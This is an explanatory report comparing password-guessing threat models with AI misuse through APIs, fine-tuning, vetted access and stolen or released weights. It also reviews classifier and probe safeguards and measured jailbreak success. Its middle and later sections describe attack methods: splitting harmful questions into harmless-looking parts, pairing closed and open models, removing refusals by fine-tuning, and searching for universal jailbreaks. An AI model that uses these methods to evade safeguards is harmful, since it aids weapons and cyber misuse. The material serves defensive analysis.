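# Online and offline threat models for AI misuse: API access versus stolen or released weights

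## Guessing passwords online and cracking them offline

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, what they can reach and what limits their number of attempts. Security engineers use two threat models for password guessing. In online guessing, the attacker enters guesses on a login page, and the page's operator can count and block them. In offline guessing, also called cracking, the attacker has stolen the operator's file of password records and tests guesses against it on their own machines, where the operator can't count or block them.

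AI misuse divides in a similar way. Some models run only on their developer's computers and answer requests over the internet. Others run on machines the developer does not control, because the developer published the model or someone stole it. For both passwords and AI, an online attacker must send every request through a service that the defender runs and can limit, log or cut off. An offline attacker has a copy of the password data or model and works on it unseen, limited only by their own resources. Password attacks are the older case, and researchers have measured them for longer.

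### Guesses at the login page

To start an online attack, an attacker needs only a login page and a valid user name. The attacker submits the most likely password, and the server checks it against its record for that account and accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the attacker submits the next most likely password. The attacker learns only from the server's replies, so the operator controls how fast the attacker can guess. The operator can make users wait longer after each failure (throttling), disable the account after a set number of failures (lockout), block the network address that sends the guesses, or alert its staff.

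Large attacks are also easy to notice. Bonneau, Herley and colleagues (2015), in *Passwords and the Evolution of Imperfect Authentication*, consider a service with a million users who each log in once a day. An attacker who tries a thousand passwords on every account sends a billion requests, about as many as the real users send in three years. If real users mistype their passwords 5% of the time, the attacker also produces as many failed logins as those users would in 60 years.

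*Reverse Online Guessing Attacks on PAKE Protocols* (2026) points out that a server that notices a flood of password guesses can stop it for every user at once. Attackers can respond by trying a few popular passwords on many accounts. The same paper cites an estimate that passwords give about 10 bits of security against this approach, roughly the protection of a random choice among a thousand options. Limiting failed logins on each account does little here because no single account sees many failures, so the operator has to count failures across accounts.

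Lockouts let anyone shut the real owner out of an account by typing enough wrong passwords. Bonneau and colleagues suspect that this is why few sites enforced a strict "three strikes" rule. By 2023, 65% of top sites used some form of rate limiting or lockout, according to *Pass2Edit*, a paper on guessing passwords that users have slightly altered.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the best-known limit on online password guessing. The current revision of its Special Publication 800-63B, *Digital Identity Guidelines*, replaced the previous one on August 1, 2025. Its chapter of technical rules, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account. The service must then disable the password until the user has registered it with the account again. NIST chose 100 as a compromise, because 100 guesses at a six-digit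 one-time code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a lower limit would send more legitimate users into account recovery. Agencies may still set a lower limit. NIST also advises services to disregard earlier failures once the owner logs in successfully, so the rule does not limit the total number of failures over a year.

An attacker's attempt budget is the number of guesses they can make before the defender blocks them or they run out of money or time. *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* describes software that uses a victim's personal details to guess their password. With a budget of 100 guesses, it found the passwords of between 12.54% and 31.63% of ordinary users. Throttling therefore works only if passwords are not too predictable, and NIST pairs it with a blocklist of common and previously leaked passwords that services must refuse. NIST considers a very long blocklist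 to be of little extra benefit because throttling stops attackers before they get far down the list.

### Cracking a stolen file

In an offline attack, the attacker first breaks into the service and copies its file of password records. A well-run service stores hashes in that file instead of the passwords themselves.

A hash function turns a password into a string of fixed length. The same password always gives the same string, and a good hash function offers no practical way to work backwards from the string to the password. When a user logs in, the server hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who steals the file of hashes can do the same on their own computer, hashing one candidate password after another until a result matches. A match reveals the password, so the attacker can log in on the first attempt without triggering the login page's limit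 on guesses.

Hashing is nearly as old as computer passwords. MIT's Compatible Time-Sharing System, which was probably the first to use passwords in 1961, stored them in readable form, and its master password file leaked at least once. Bonneau and colleagues credit Roger Needham and Mike Guy of the University of Cambridge with proposing, later in the 1960s, that systems store hashes instead. In 1979 Robert Morris and Ken Thompson described two refinements to password hashing on the Unix operating system, and both refinements are still standard.

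One defence is a salt, a random value that the service generates for each account, mixes into the password before hashing and stores beside the hash. The salt need not be secret, because its purpose is to give two users with the same password different hashes. Without salts, an attacker can look hashes up in a table that somebody else has already computed. In 2015 free tables could reverse MD5, an old and fast hash function, for any password of up to 10 letters and digits. Bonneau and colleagues estimated that such a table would cover 99.7% of users of low-value accounts. *Cracked in under a minute* (2026), by the security company Kaspersky, explains that an attacker can also compare each computed hash with every record in an unsalted file, so cracking all the passwords takes little longer than cracking one. With salts, the attacker has to start again for each account.

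The other refinement is making the hash deliberately slow, which *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on hardening stored passwords, also traces to Morris and Thompson. The service picks a hash function that takes a lot of computing, often because it repeats an internal step thousands of times. A user who logs in runs the function once and does not notice a delay of ten milliseconds, but an attacker has to run it for every guess. Security engineers call this required computation the work factor. In bcrypt, a widely used slow hash, the operator sets it with a "cost" number, and each increase of one doubles the work. NIST requires services to salt and hash their passwords, and advises them to set the work factor as high as their servers can handle and to raise it as computers get faster.

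### What a guess costs

The time needed to crack a password offline is the number of guesses divided by the hashing speed, and the cost is that time multiplied by the hardware's rental rate.

Suppose an attacker wants to make 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) guesses at one account's password. One RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, computes 219.5 billion MD5 hashes a second, according to *Do AI GPUs Make Password Cracking Faster?*, a benchmark comparison from the password-security company Specops. At that rate, the guesses take 10¹⁴ ÷ (2.195 × 10¹¹) ≈ 456 seconds, or 7.6 minutes. Specops' *Cracking bcrypt* puts the rent for a machine with eight such cards at about $5 an hour, or 62.5 cents per card, so the attack costs about 8 cents.

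Suppose the service used bcrypt with a work factor of 10, which means 1,024 rounds of hashing. In *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds*, a post on the forum for the cracking program Hashcat, maxdha (2025) reported about 9,900 guesses a second from each card. Published benchmarks are higher, at around 300,000 a second, because they use a work factor of 5, which requires 1/32 as many rounds. At 9,900 guesses a second, one card would take 320 years to make 10¹⁴ guesses, at a cost of about $1.75 million. A thousand cards would finish in four months at the same total cost.

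| Guesses at one account | MD5, one card | bcrypt at cost 10, one card |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 5 millionths of a second | 101 seconds, 2 cents |
| 10¹⁰ | a twentieth of a second | 12 days, $175 |
| 10¹⁴ | 7.6 minutes, 8 cents | 320 years, $1.75 million |

At the same rates, an attacker can try 10¹⁴ guesses against a million accounts with unsalted MD5 hashes for about 8 cents, because one run covers the whole file. If each account has its own salt, the attacker needs a million runs, which cost about $79,000.

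Faster hardware erodes these defences. *ARMOR* recounts that in 2012 a cluster of 25 graphics cards could test 350 billion hashes a second in NTLM, a fast format used by Windows. Specops measured 340 billion a second on a single RTX 5090, a current gaming card. AI chips have not directly added much to this speed. Nvidia's H200, which costs more than $30,000, was slower than the RTX 5090 on every hash Specops tested. Defenders can raise the work factor to keep up, but their own hashing then takes longer too. Specops needed 1.2 hours to produce 750,000 bcrypt hashes at a work factor of 12 and nearly 5 hours at 14.

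Slow hashing also does little to protect a bad password. If a password is among the million most common, the top row of the table applies, and even bcrypt at cost 10 delays the attacker by less than two minutes. Many people have similarly weak passwords. Kaspersky took 231 million unique passwords from leaks between 2023 and 2026 and estimated how long one RTX 5090 would take to crack them if they were hashed with MD5. It found that 48% could be cracked within a minute and 60% within an hour, while 23% would take more than a year.

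### The gap between a million guesses and a hundred trillion

*An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research* (Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, 2014) gives separate thresholds for how strong a password must be against online and offline guessing. A password that can survive 10⁶ guesses is probably safe from online guessing. To be probably safe from offline guessing, it has to survive 10¹⁴, a hundred million times as many.

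In *Pushing on String* (Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, 2016), the lower threshold is the most guesses anyone should expect from an online attack, and the upper one is the fewest to expect from a credible offline attack. The upper threshold comes from a scenario in which 1,000 graphics cards, each making 10 billion guesses a second, work for four months on a million accounts. That is about 10²⁰ guesses in all, or 10¹⁴ per account. The same number of today's cards would make about 2 × 10¹⁵ guesses per account against MD5 in that time, but only about 10⁸ against bcrypt at cost 10.

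The three researchers call the range between the thresholds the "don't care" region. If one password survives 10⁷ guesses and another survives 10¹³, an online attacker runs out of attempts before finding either, while an offline attacker with 10¹⁴ guesses finds both. The user who memorised the harder password gained nothing from the extra work. The researchers claim that guessing attacks are either online or offline, with nothing in between, so added strength helps only if it carries the password past the upper threshold.

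Few passwords are strong enough to survive an offline attack. *Pushing on String* cites a test of passwords at Carnegie Mellon University in which 48% fell within 10¹⁴ guesses, even though the rules required at least eight characters and all four character types. In a comparison of eight password policies, every policy lost at least 10% of accounts within 10¹¹ guesses. Losing that many matters because an intruder in a company network can use one account to reach others, and the paper estimates that an intruder with a tenth of the accounts can get at nearly everything. If so, strong passwords on the remaining accounts would not protect the network. The paper concludes that organisations with strict rules about capitals, digits and symbols fare no better in an offline attack than organisations without them. NIST now forbids such rules and instead asks for at least 15 characters where the password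 is the only thing protecting the account.

The "don't care" region is drawn with sharp edges for simplicity, but risk tapers off gradually on both sides, and *Pushing on String* calls its thresholds coarse. The table of costs also suggests that extra strength within the region can be worthwhile when the service hashes slowly. A password that takes 10¹² guesses to find would cost an attacker about $17,500 under bcrypt at cost 10, more than most accounts are worth, but a fraction of a cent under MD5. The paper allows for this by letting the operator move the upper threshold, which falls from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁰ with ten thousand rounds of hashing. Its model also leaves out people who reuse a password on several sites, who may still benefit if the password resists cracking after one site's password file leaks.

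Throttling limits how many guesses an online attacker can make. Slow hashing defends against offline cracking but can't replace throttling. If a server takes ten milliseconds to check each password and never limits attempts, an attacker can make a million guesses in 2 hours and 47 minutes.

A service can prevent offline cracking by computing its password records with a secret key kept inside a hardware security module, a sealed device that answers yes or no to each password check and never releases the key. A thief who copies the file of records can't test guesses without the device, and so is back to guessing online. This protection fails if the key leaks along with the file. NIST recommends this kind of arrangement, and *Pushing on String* rates it above anything users can do by choosing better passwords.

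### How often cracking matters

Florêncio and colleagues found in 2014 that offline cracking, the usual justification for demanding complicated passwords, occurs in much more limited circumstances than people generally believed, and in only a minority of the breaches then recently reported. The attacker must get the password file, and it must contain salted hashes, since anything weaker can be attacked in easier ways. The operator must also fail to notice the theft, or fail to make users change their passwords, before the cracking is done.

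The condition about storage ruled out many real cases. If a service stores passwords in plaintext (readable form), a thief who takes the file can read even the strongest ones. An attacker without the file can only guess online, and a moderately strong password already survives that. Any further strength is therefore wasted at such a site, and Florêncio and colleagues say the same of sites that encrypt passwords reversibly. Bonneau and colleagues cite an estimate that over 40% of sites stored passwords unhashed. Their list of large leaks includes RockYou (plaintext), LinkedIn (hashed without salts) and Adobe (reversible encryption).

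They also argue that research had given cracking too much attention compared with malware that records keystrokes and phishing pages that trick users into typing their passwords. A long password doesn't protect against either. These findings are more than ten years old, and storage practices may have improved since, which would make cracking relevant to a larger share of thefts. But many breached sites did not force a password reset because they feared losing users, so attackers who had hashes to crack had more time to use the passwords they recovered.

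### Terms for AI models

With AI, the file an attacker would want is the model itself, which is only partly comparable to a password file. A trained model consists largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

Many developers keep their models' weights on their own computers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends a request to the model on those computers and receives the answer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

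Developers train most models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is a way of writing or arranging a request so that the model answers it despite this training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small set of data. Businesses use it to adapt a model to their own work, and it can add or remove behaviours, including refusals. Some providers offer fine-tuning through their API, where they can inspect the data that customers submit. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model on their own hardware.

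## How far the password comparison fits AI models

Most of the terms used for password attacks have a counterpart in AI misuse.

| Password security | AI models | What the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Login page | API | Every attempt passes through the defender's computers |
| Password guess | Jailbreak attempt | The defender can refuse it, and the attacker can try again |
| Account lockout | Account ban | The defender stops further attempts |
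| Stolen file of hashes | Stolen weights | The attacker works on a copy, unseen |
| Slow hashing | Tamper resistance | The defence stays in the copy and adds to the attacker's computing costs |

Tamper resistance means how much further training a safeguard inside the weights survives before it fails.

The comparison holds best for who controls the computer. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that a provider can block an API user at any time but cannot block someone running the model on their own hardware. The comparison is weaker for what the attacker wants and what happens once they have it.

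### Stolen weights are closer to plaintext passwords

Losing a model's weights is closer to losing a file of plaintext passwords than a file of hashed ones. A thief with hashes still has to guess the passwords, whereas someone who steals weights can run the model straight away on suitable hardware.

The weights include the model's refusal training, and a thief who wants harmful answers may have to remove it by fine-tuning. Tamper resistance would make that removal take much more work, as slow hashing does for password guessing. But slow hashing adds work to every guess, while an attacker has to remove a safeguard only once. The altered model then answers every later request without extra computation, and anyone who receives a copy doesn't have to repeat the removal.

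Slow hashing also works because an attacker needs far more hashes than a real user does, but a harmful answer from a model takes about as much computing as a harmless one of the same length. Running a large model is still expensive. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek v3, a large open-weight model, needed eight Nvidia H200 chips in early 2025, which cost about $256,000 without servers. But attackers can rent chips, and small models in the DeepSeek family could already run on a personal computer.

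After a breach, a service can make every user choose a new password, and the stolen file then loses most of its value at that site. A developer can do something similar only with a model it still hosts. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that days after unveiling Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took them offline to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not have switched off a copy on somebody else's machines. Websites that distribute open-weight models can delist one, but this only limits how many more people get it.

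Copied weights lose value as better models appear. A thief's advantage over the general public ends when an open-weight model matches the stolen one. But a stolen model that could help with a harmful task on the day of the theft can still do so years later, unless defenders have made the task harder, for example by patching the software it could attack.

### One jailbreak can serve many people

A correct password guess opens one account, or a few if the owner reuses it. A universal jailbreak is one method that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a given domain, and it can work for anyone who learns it. This makes it more like a flaw in the login software than a guessed password.

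A limit on attempts is less effective against jailbreaking than against password guessing. NIST's limit of 100 consecutive failures applies to the account under attack, so a thousand strangers guessing at one account share the same 100 guesses. A jailbreak attempt doesn't target a victim's account, so the developer has to count attempts against the attacker's own account, and a banned attacker may be able to open another. A thousand people with 100 attempts each have 100,000 between them, and if they share what they learn, they can all use a jailbreak that one of them finds.

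Sharing a jailbreak also risks exposing it to the developer, which gives an attacker a reason to keep a good one secret. A developer that learns of a universal jailbreak can try to block it for every user at once, for example by updating a classifier. A classifier is a separate model or small detector that flags or blocks harmful exchanges. Passwords differ in this respect, because a site operator who discovers that someone has guessed one password learns little about which password will be guessed next.

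### Harmful help comes in degrees

A login page accepts one right answer for each account, and a password that is nearly right is worth nothing. A model's answer can be complete, or partly wrong, or just good enough to save the reader a week of searching. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measure this with what they call misuse uplift:

uplift = (share of harmful tasks completed by attacking a strong, guarded model) − (share completed with a weak, unguarded model)

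If an attacker completes 50% of the tasks by attacking the guarded model and 20% with the weak model alone, the uplift is 30 percentage points. If the guarded model gives only answers the weak model could have given, the uplift is zero.

The researchers tested this on 50 multiple-choice biology questions, chosen because safety-trained models refused them and weak models usually got them wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly when asked directly. When the researchers split each question into parts that looked harmless, using at most 12 requests to GPT-5 per question, the rate rose to 45% with one version of the method and 51% with another. Splitting made little difference with o3-mini, an older OpenAI model that answered 78% correctly when asked directly. Some of the correct answers will have been lucky guesses, and answering a quiz question correctly is far short of building a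 working weapon.

Twelve requests is far below any limit that would be practical for paying customers, so a cap on volume would not have stopped this. GPT-5 declined about half of the parts, and a defender could notice those refusals, but only by looking at a user's requests together. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) likewise says that the most sophisticated misuse of Anthropic's service can be spread over many sessions and accounts. For this reason, the company began storing data for 30 days with Fable 5 instead of checking each exchange and discarding it.

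### Routes between the public API and a private copy

Florêncio and colleagues could treat password guessing as either online or offline, but AI developers offer several kinds of access between an ordinary API account and a copy of the weights.

| Access route | What the user gains | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API account | Answers that pass the safeguards | Block requests, keep logs, ban the user |
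| Fine-tuning through an API | Influence over how the model behaves | Screen the training data, test and withdraw the result |
| Vetted-customer programme | Fewer blocks on sensitive work | Check identity, keep some blocks, end access |
| Hosting by a cloud partner | The same model through another company | Set terms, but rely on the partner for some monitoring |
| Staff or contractor access | Internal versions, sometimes the weights | Restrict permissions, log activity, dismiss the person |
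| Private copy of the weights | Full control of the model | Nothing technical |

**Fine-tuning through an API.** The customer supplies examples, and the provider trains a version of the model on them and hosts the result. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*

A 2026 paper on protecting fine-tuning services assumes an attacker who controls all the training examples while the provider controls the training itself. In this setting, the customer never receives the weights and can use the tuned model only through the provider's normal interface. Providers also run classifiers on the submitted examples and reject datasets with too much flagged content, according to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025). The weak point is the model's refusal training, which fine-tuning can override even when the customer means no harm, as Solaiman and colleagues note.

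OpenAI restricted this route in May 2026, when it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before. Existing customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to an email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

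**Vetted-customer programmes.** Security professionals need help with work that resembles an attack, such as checking whether a flaw in their own software is exploitable. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that its generally available models block most cyber work, and sets out three access tiers with fewer blocks for approved users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a similar shift at OpenAI, from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

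Most approved users still face some blocks. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a scheme in which verified defenders met fewer refusals when analysing malware, but OpenAI still blocked credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. A smaller group received GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive and did not expect to be much more capable. For that group, the company relied more on verification, monitoring and agreed limits on use.

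Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. Individuals can apply only for the Defense Access tier, and Anthropic reviews organisations for the Specialized Access tier together with the US government. An approved company needs separate permission to use the model on behalf of its own customers, because otherwise people Anthropic had never checked could benefit from the looser rules.

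A vetted account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so the security of actual passwords matters too. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials. Since June 1, 2026, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive cyber models to have phishing-resistant account security. Anthropic has given Defense Access customers until December 15, 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant login.

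**Hosting by a cloud partner.** Many businesses use models through a cloud company such as Amazon, whose Bedrock service offers models from several developers. Bedrock users hold no weights, but Amazon takes over part of the monitoring. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, published by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, states that AWS stores traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, with exemptions for some customers. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only the traffic that classifiers flag. AWS can suspend a customer, but it does not share the stored traffic with the model's developer. If someone splits a task between Bedrock and the developer's own API, each company therefore has only part of the record.

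Members of Anthropic's cyber programme who use Google's Agent Platform must turn on data sharing with Anthropic. On Bedrock, Anthropic offers the programme only to customers with an exemption from data retention, because Bedrock did not yet support the human review of flags that the programme normally requires. As of October 2026, those customers could have both fewer blocking classifiers and no stored logs, so preventing misuse depended heavily on the initial vetting.

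Under Anthropic's planned replacement, customers would keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic's automated systems would search them for misuse. Alerts would go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee would have to review them. A bank could use this to catch a rogue employee or an intruder with stolen credentials. It would be a weaker check on an organisation whose own managers are behind the misuse.

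Some of a developer's staff and contractors test models before the safeguards are complete, and some need the weights to train or run a model. Refusals and classifiers may not restrict them at all, so the developer depends on vetting, permissions and internal logs. As a warning from ordinary computer security, Florêncio and colleagues cite Edward Snowden, who started from one account and compromised an enormous share of the secrets on the US National Security Agency's network. A developer can monitor an employee who queries an internal model, but loses that control if the employee copies the weights to a private machine. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, notes that a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI included insider-threat programmes as well as protection against weight theft.

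### Preparing offline and attacking online

An attacker can also combine offline and online attacks. They can test jailbreaks on an open-weight model as often as they like, unseen, and send only the most promising to a closed one. The closed model's developer then sees a few attempts instead of thousands. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) notes that attackers have often developed jailbreaks on open models and transferred them to closed ones. Password thieves do something similar when they crack a password file from one site and try the passwords on another, where some people have reused them.

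The password comparison is imperfect because an open model only approximates the closed one, whereas a reused password either works or doesn't. The attacker also has to test online against any classifiers that exist only on the developer's servers, and the developer can log those attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested another way to combine models, in which each does part of the harmful task. In 300 test cases, they asked for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, a closed model from Anthropic, succeeded in none alone because it nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, succeeded in at most about 3%, largely because it was not capable enough. Using both models together, the researchers succeeded in 43%. Claude's refusals did not prevent this because it did only work that looked legitimate.

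These models are now old, and the researchers used another AI model to judge the code, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%. The combinations generally worked better when either model was stronger. A developer that tests its closed model alone can therefore underestimate the risk, and the risk can grow after launch if someone releases a better open model.

### Theft and deliberate release

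Theft and release both end the developer's control over the weights. After a release, investigators will also struggle to trace an attack to a particular open-weight model, according to De Gregorio.

Release gives the weights to everyone, including criminals, but also security teams and researchers who can study the model's weaknesses. Users may not need their own hardware, because other companies can host the model and sell access to it. These hosts can monitor their customers, but a customer banned by one host can move to another or run the model privately. Because the developer chooses when to release the weights, it can first test what people might do with them and hold back a model that seems too dangerous.

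A theft may give the weights to only one group. That group needs the hardware and skill to run the model, so far fewer people can misuse it than after a release. But the stolen model may be one that the developer had judged too dangerous to release or had not finished testing. The group also has a reason to keep its copy secret, since publicity would alert defenders and sharing the weights publicly would give rivals the same model. If the developer does not notice the theft, it cannot warn anyone, and outsiders will prepare for attacks that use the models they know about. Nobody knows how often this happens, because a theft that stays secret leaves no public record.

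A thief who keeps a stolen model secret may later publish it, sell it or lose it to another thief. Once the model is public, it is as hard to recall as one the developer released on purpose, but the developer has had no chance to decide whether it was safe to release.

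## Refusals and classifiers: what each request must get past

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can check each request before the model answers and each answer before the customer receives it. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of how it does this. Outside testers have measured how long skilled attackers take to get past its safeguards and those of other developers.

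### The layers around a model

The model's refusal training is one layer, which adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model but does little on its own against people trying to get around it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a Claude model on jailbreaks about chemical weapons that they had kept out of the classifiers' training data. The model refused 14% of them with its refusal training alone, and adding classifiers raised the share blocked to more than 95%.

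More accurate classifiers tend to use more computing power. Anthropic's current design therefore uses a lightweight classifier to decide when to run a more demanding one. The lightweight one, called a probe, scores every exchange while the model is still writing its answer. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate language model that Anthropic has trained to recognise harmful content. The system combines the two scores and blocks the exchange if the result is too high, even if the model is halfway through its answer.

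A flag from the probe only sends the exchange to the larger classifier for a closer check, so Anthropic can let the probe flag far more than it expects to block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long test of the design on real customer traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The larger classifier therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received.

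Anthropic built that system to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, published in June, describes the same two stages for hacking requests. When the system blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable Claude model usually answers it instead.

### How a probe scores an exchange

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and it uses them to choose what to write next. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight of its own, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

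p = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, W is the probe's list of weights, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any total z into a number between 0 and 1. A total of −3 gives a probability of about 5%, a total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 3 gives about 95%. Training finds values of W and b that separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones, without changing the main model.

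Cunningham and colleagues adjusted the training in two ways. They averaged the totals over 16 consecutive tokens, because a single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless conversation. They also gave more weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. When a harmful and a harmless exchange share the same harmless opening, ordinary training pushes the probe towards 50% on that opening. The extra weight lets the probe score the opening as harmless and react only to what follows.

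Probes take little compute because they use activations the model has already computed. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the researchers calculated that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with only 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

The researchers tested their probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people tried to jailbreak earlier systems. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe, which performed nearly as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that uses much more compute. The probe and the classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. However, because the attacks were recorded, nobody could adapt them after the probe caught them, as a live attacker would.

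### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Sharma and colleagues used one classifier for requests and another for answers. They wrote a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

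The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of jailbreaks in automated tests, but the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the stricter prototype.

Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the 2025 design and found new ways past it. One weakness was that the output classifier judged answers without the requests that prompted them. They replaced the input and output classifiers with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange, then reduced the computation by screening traffic with a smaller classifier. Finally, they replaced the smaller one with the probe.

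They compared the systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get successful answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons. An answer counts as successful if it scores at least half as well as an unguarded model's answer on a list of expected details. Language models write the lists and score the answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Traffic refused |
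|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier (January 2026) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The computing figures in the table are relative to the 2025 design's classifiers, not to the model they guard, so the newest system needs 3.5% as much computing as those classifiers. If they added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, as Sharma and colleagues reported for theirs, the newest system adds less than 1%.

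How much the refusal rate improved depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073%. The newest system also refuses slightly more often than the two systems before it.

### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Attacks on the newest system took an estimated 1,736 hours in total, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The researchers report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, because no attack answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. But elsewhere in the paper, they define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions in a domain. The attack they did find answered at least six of the eight, so it arguably meets that definition.

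One discovery is also too few to estimate a rate precisely. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If every attempt had the same small chance of success, that design would still have shown one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed half of the questions and the reward scheme between campaigns. The results suggest the new system is harder to break, but they don't show how much harder, which matters for estimating how many attempts an attacker would need.

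People in a bounty programme may not be the strongest attackers either. For the system that used a small classifier before the large one, no bounty participant found a jailbreak that got it to answer every question in enough detail. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated technique that it said could generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

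### How long experts need

AISI tests safeguards in partnership with several developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, stated that AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

The time experts needed to jailbreak some systems had risen sharply. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. For the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public. For the later one, an expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than 7 hours, or about 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

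AISI did not name the models. If they came from different developers, some of the 40-fold gap may reflect how much each company invested rather than progress over six months. AISI found large differences even among very recent models, and basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some of them.

More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences.

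### Jailbreaks can make the answers worse

Some jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two that had worked against the 2025 design, measuring their effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four answer choices each, where random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one jailbreak and to 49% under the other.

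Such a loss could protect especially against novices. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice needs reliable answers for nearly every step of a complex process, because they can't tell which answers are wrong. An expert could correct some of the errors, but also needs the model's help less.

Developers can't count on this effect. The two scores differ by almost 17 percentage points, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find jailbreaks that preserve more of the model's ability. AISI reports that its universal jailbreaks extracted forbidden information almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would have given.

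### Results for 2026 models

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, compared four developers' flagship models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined publicly known techniques into jailbreaks, choosing 1,000 combinations at random and 500 with expert guidance. They counted a combination as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

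| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000 |

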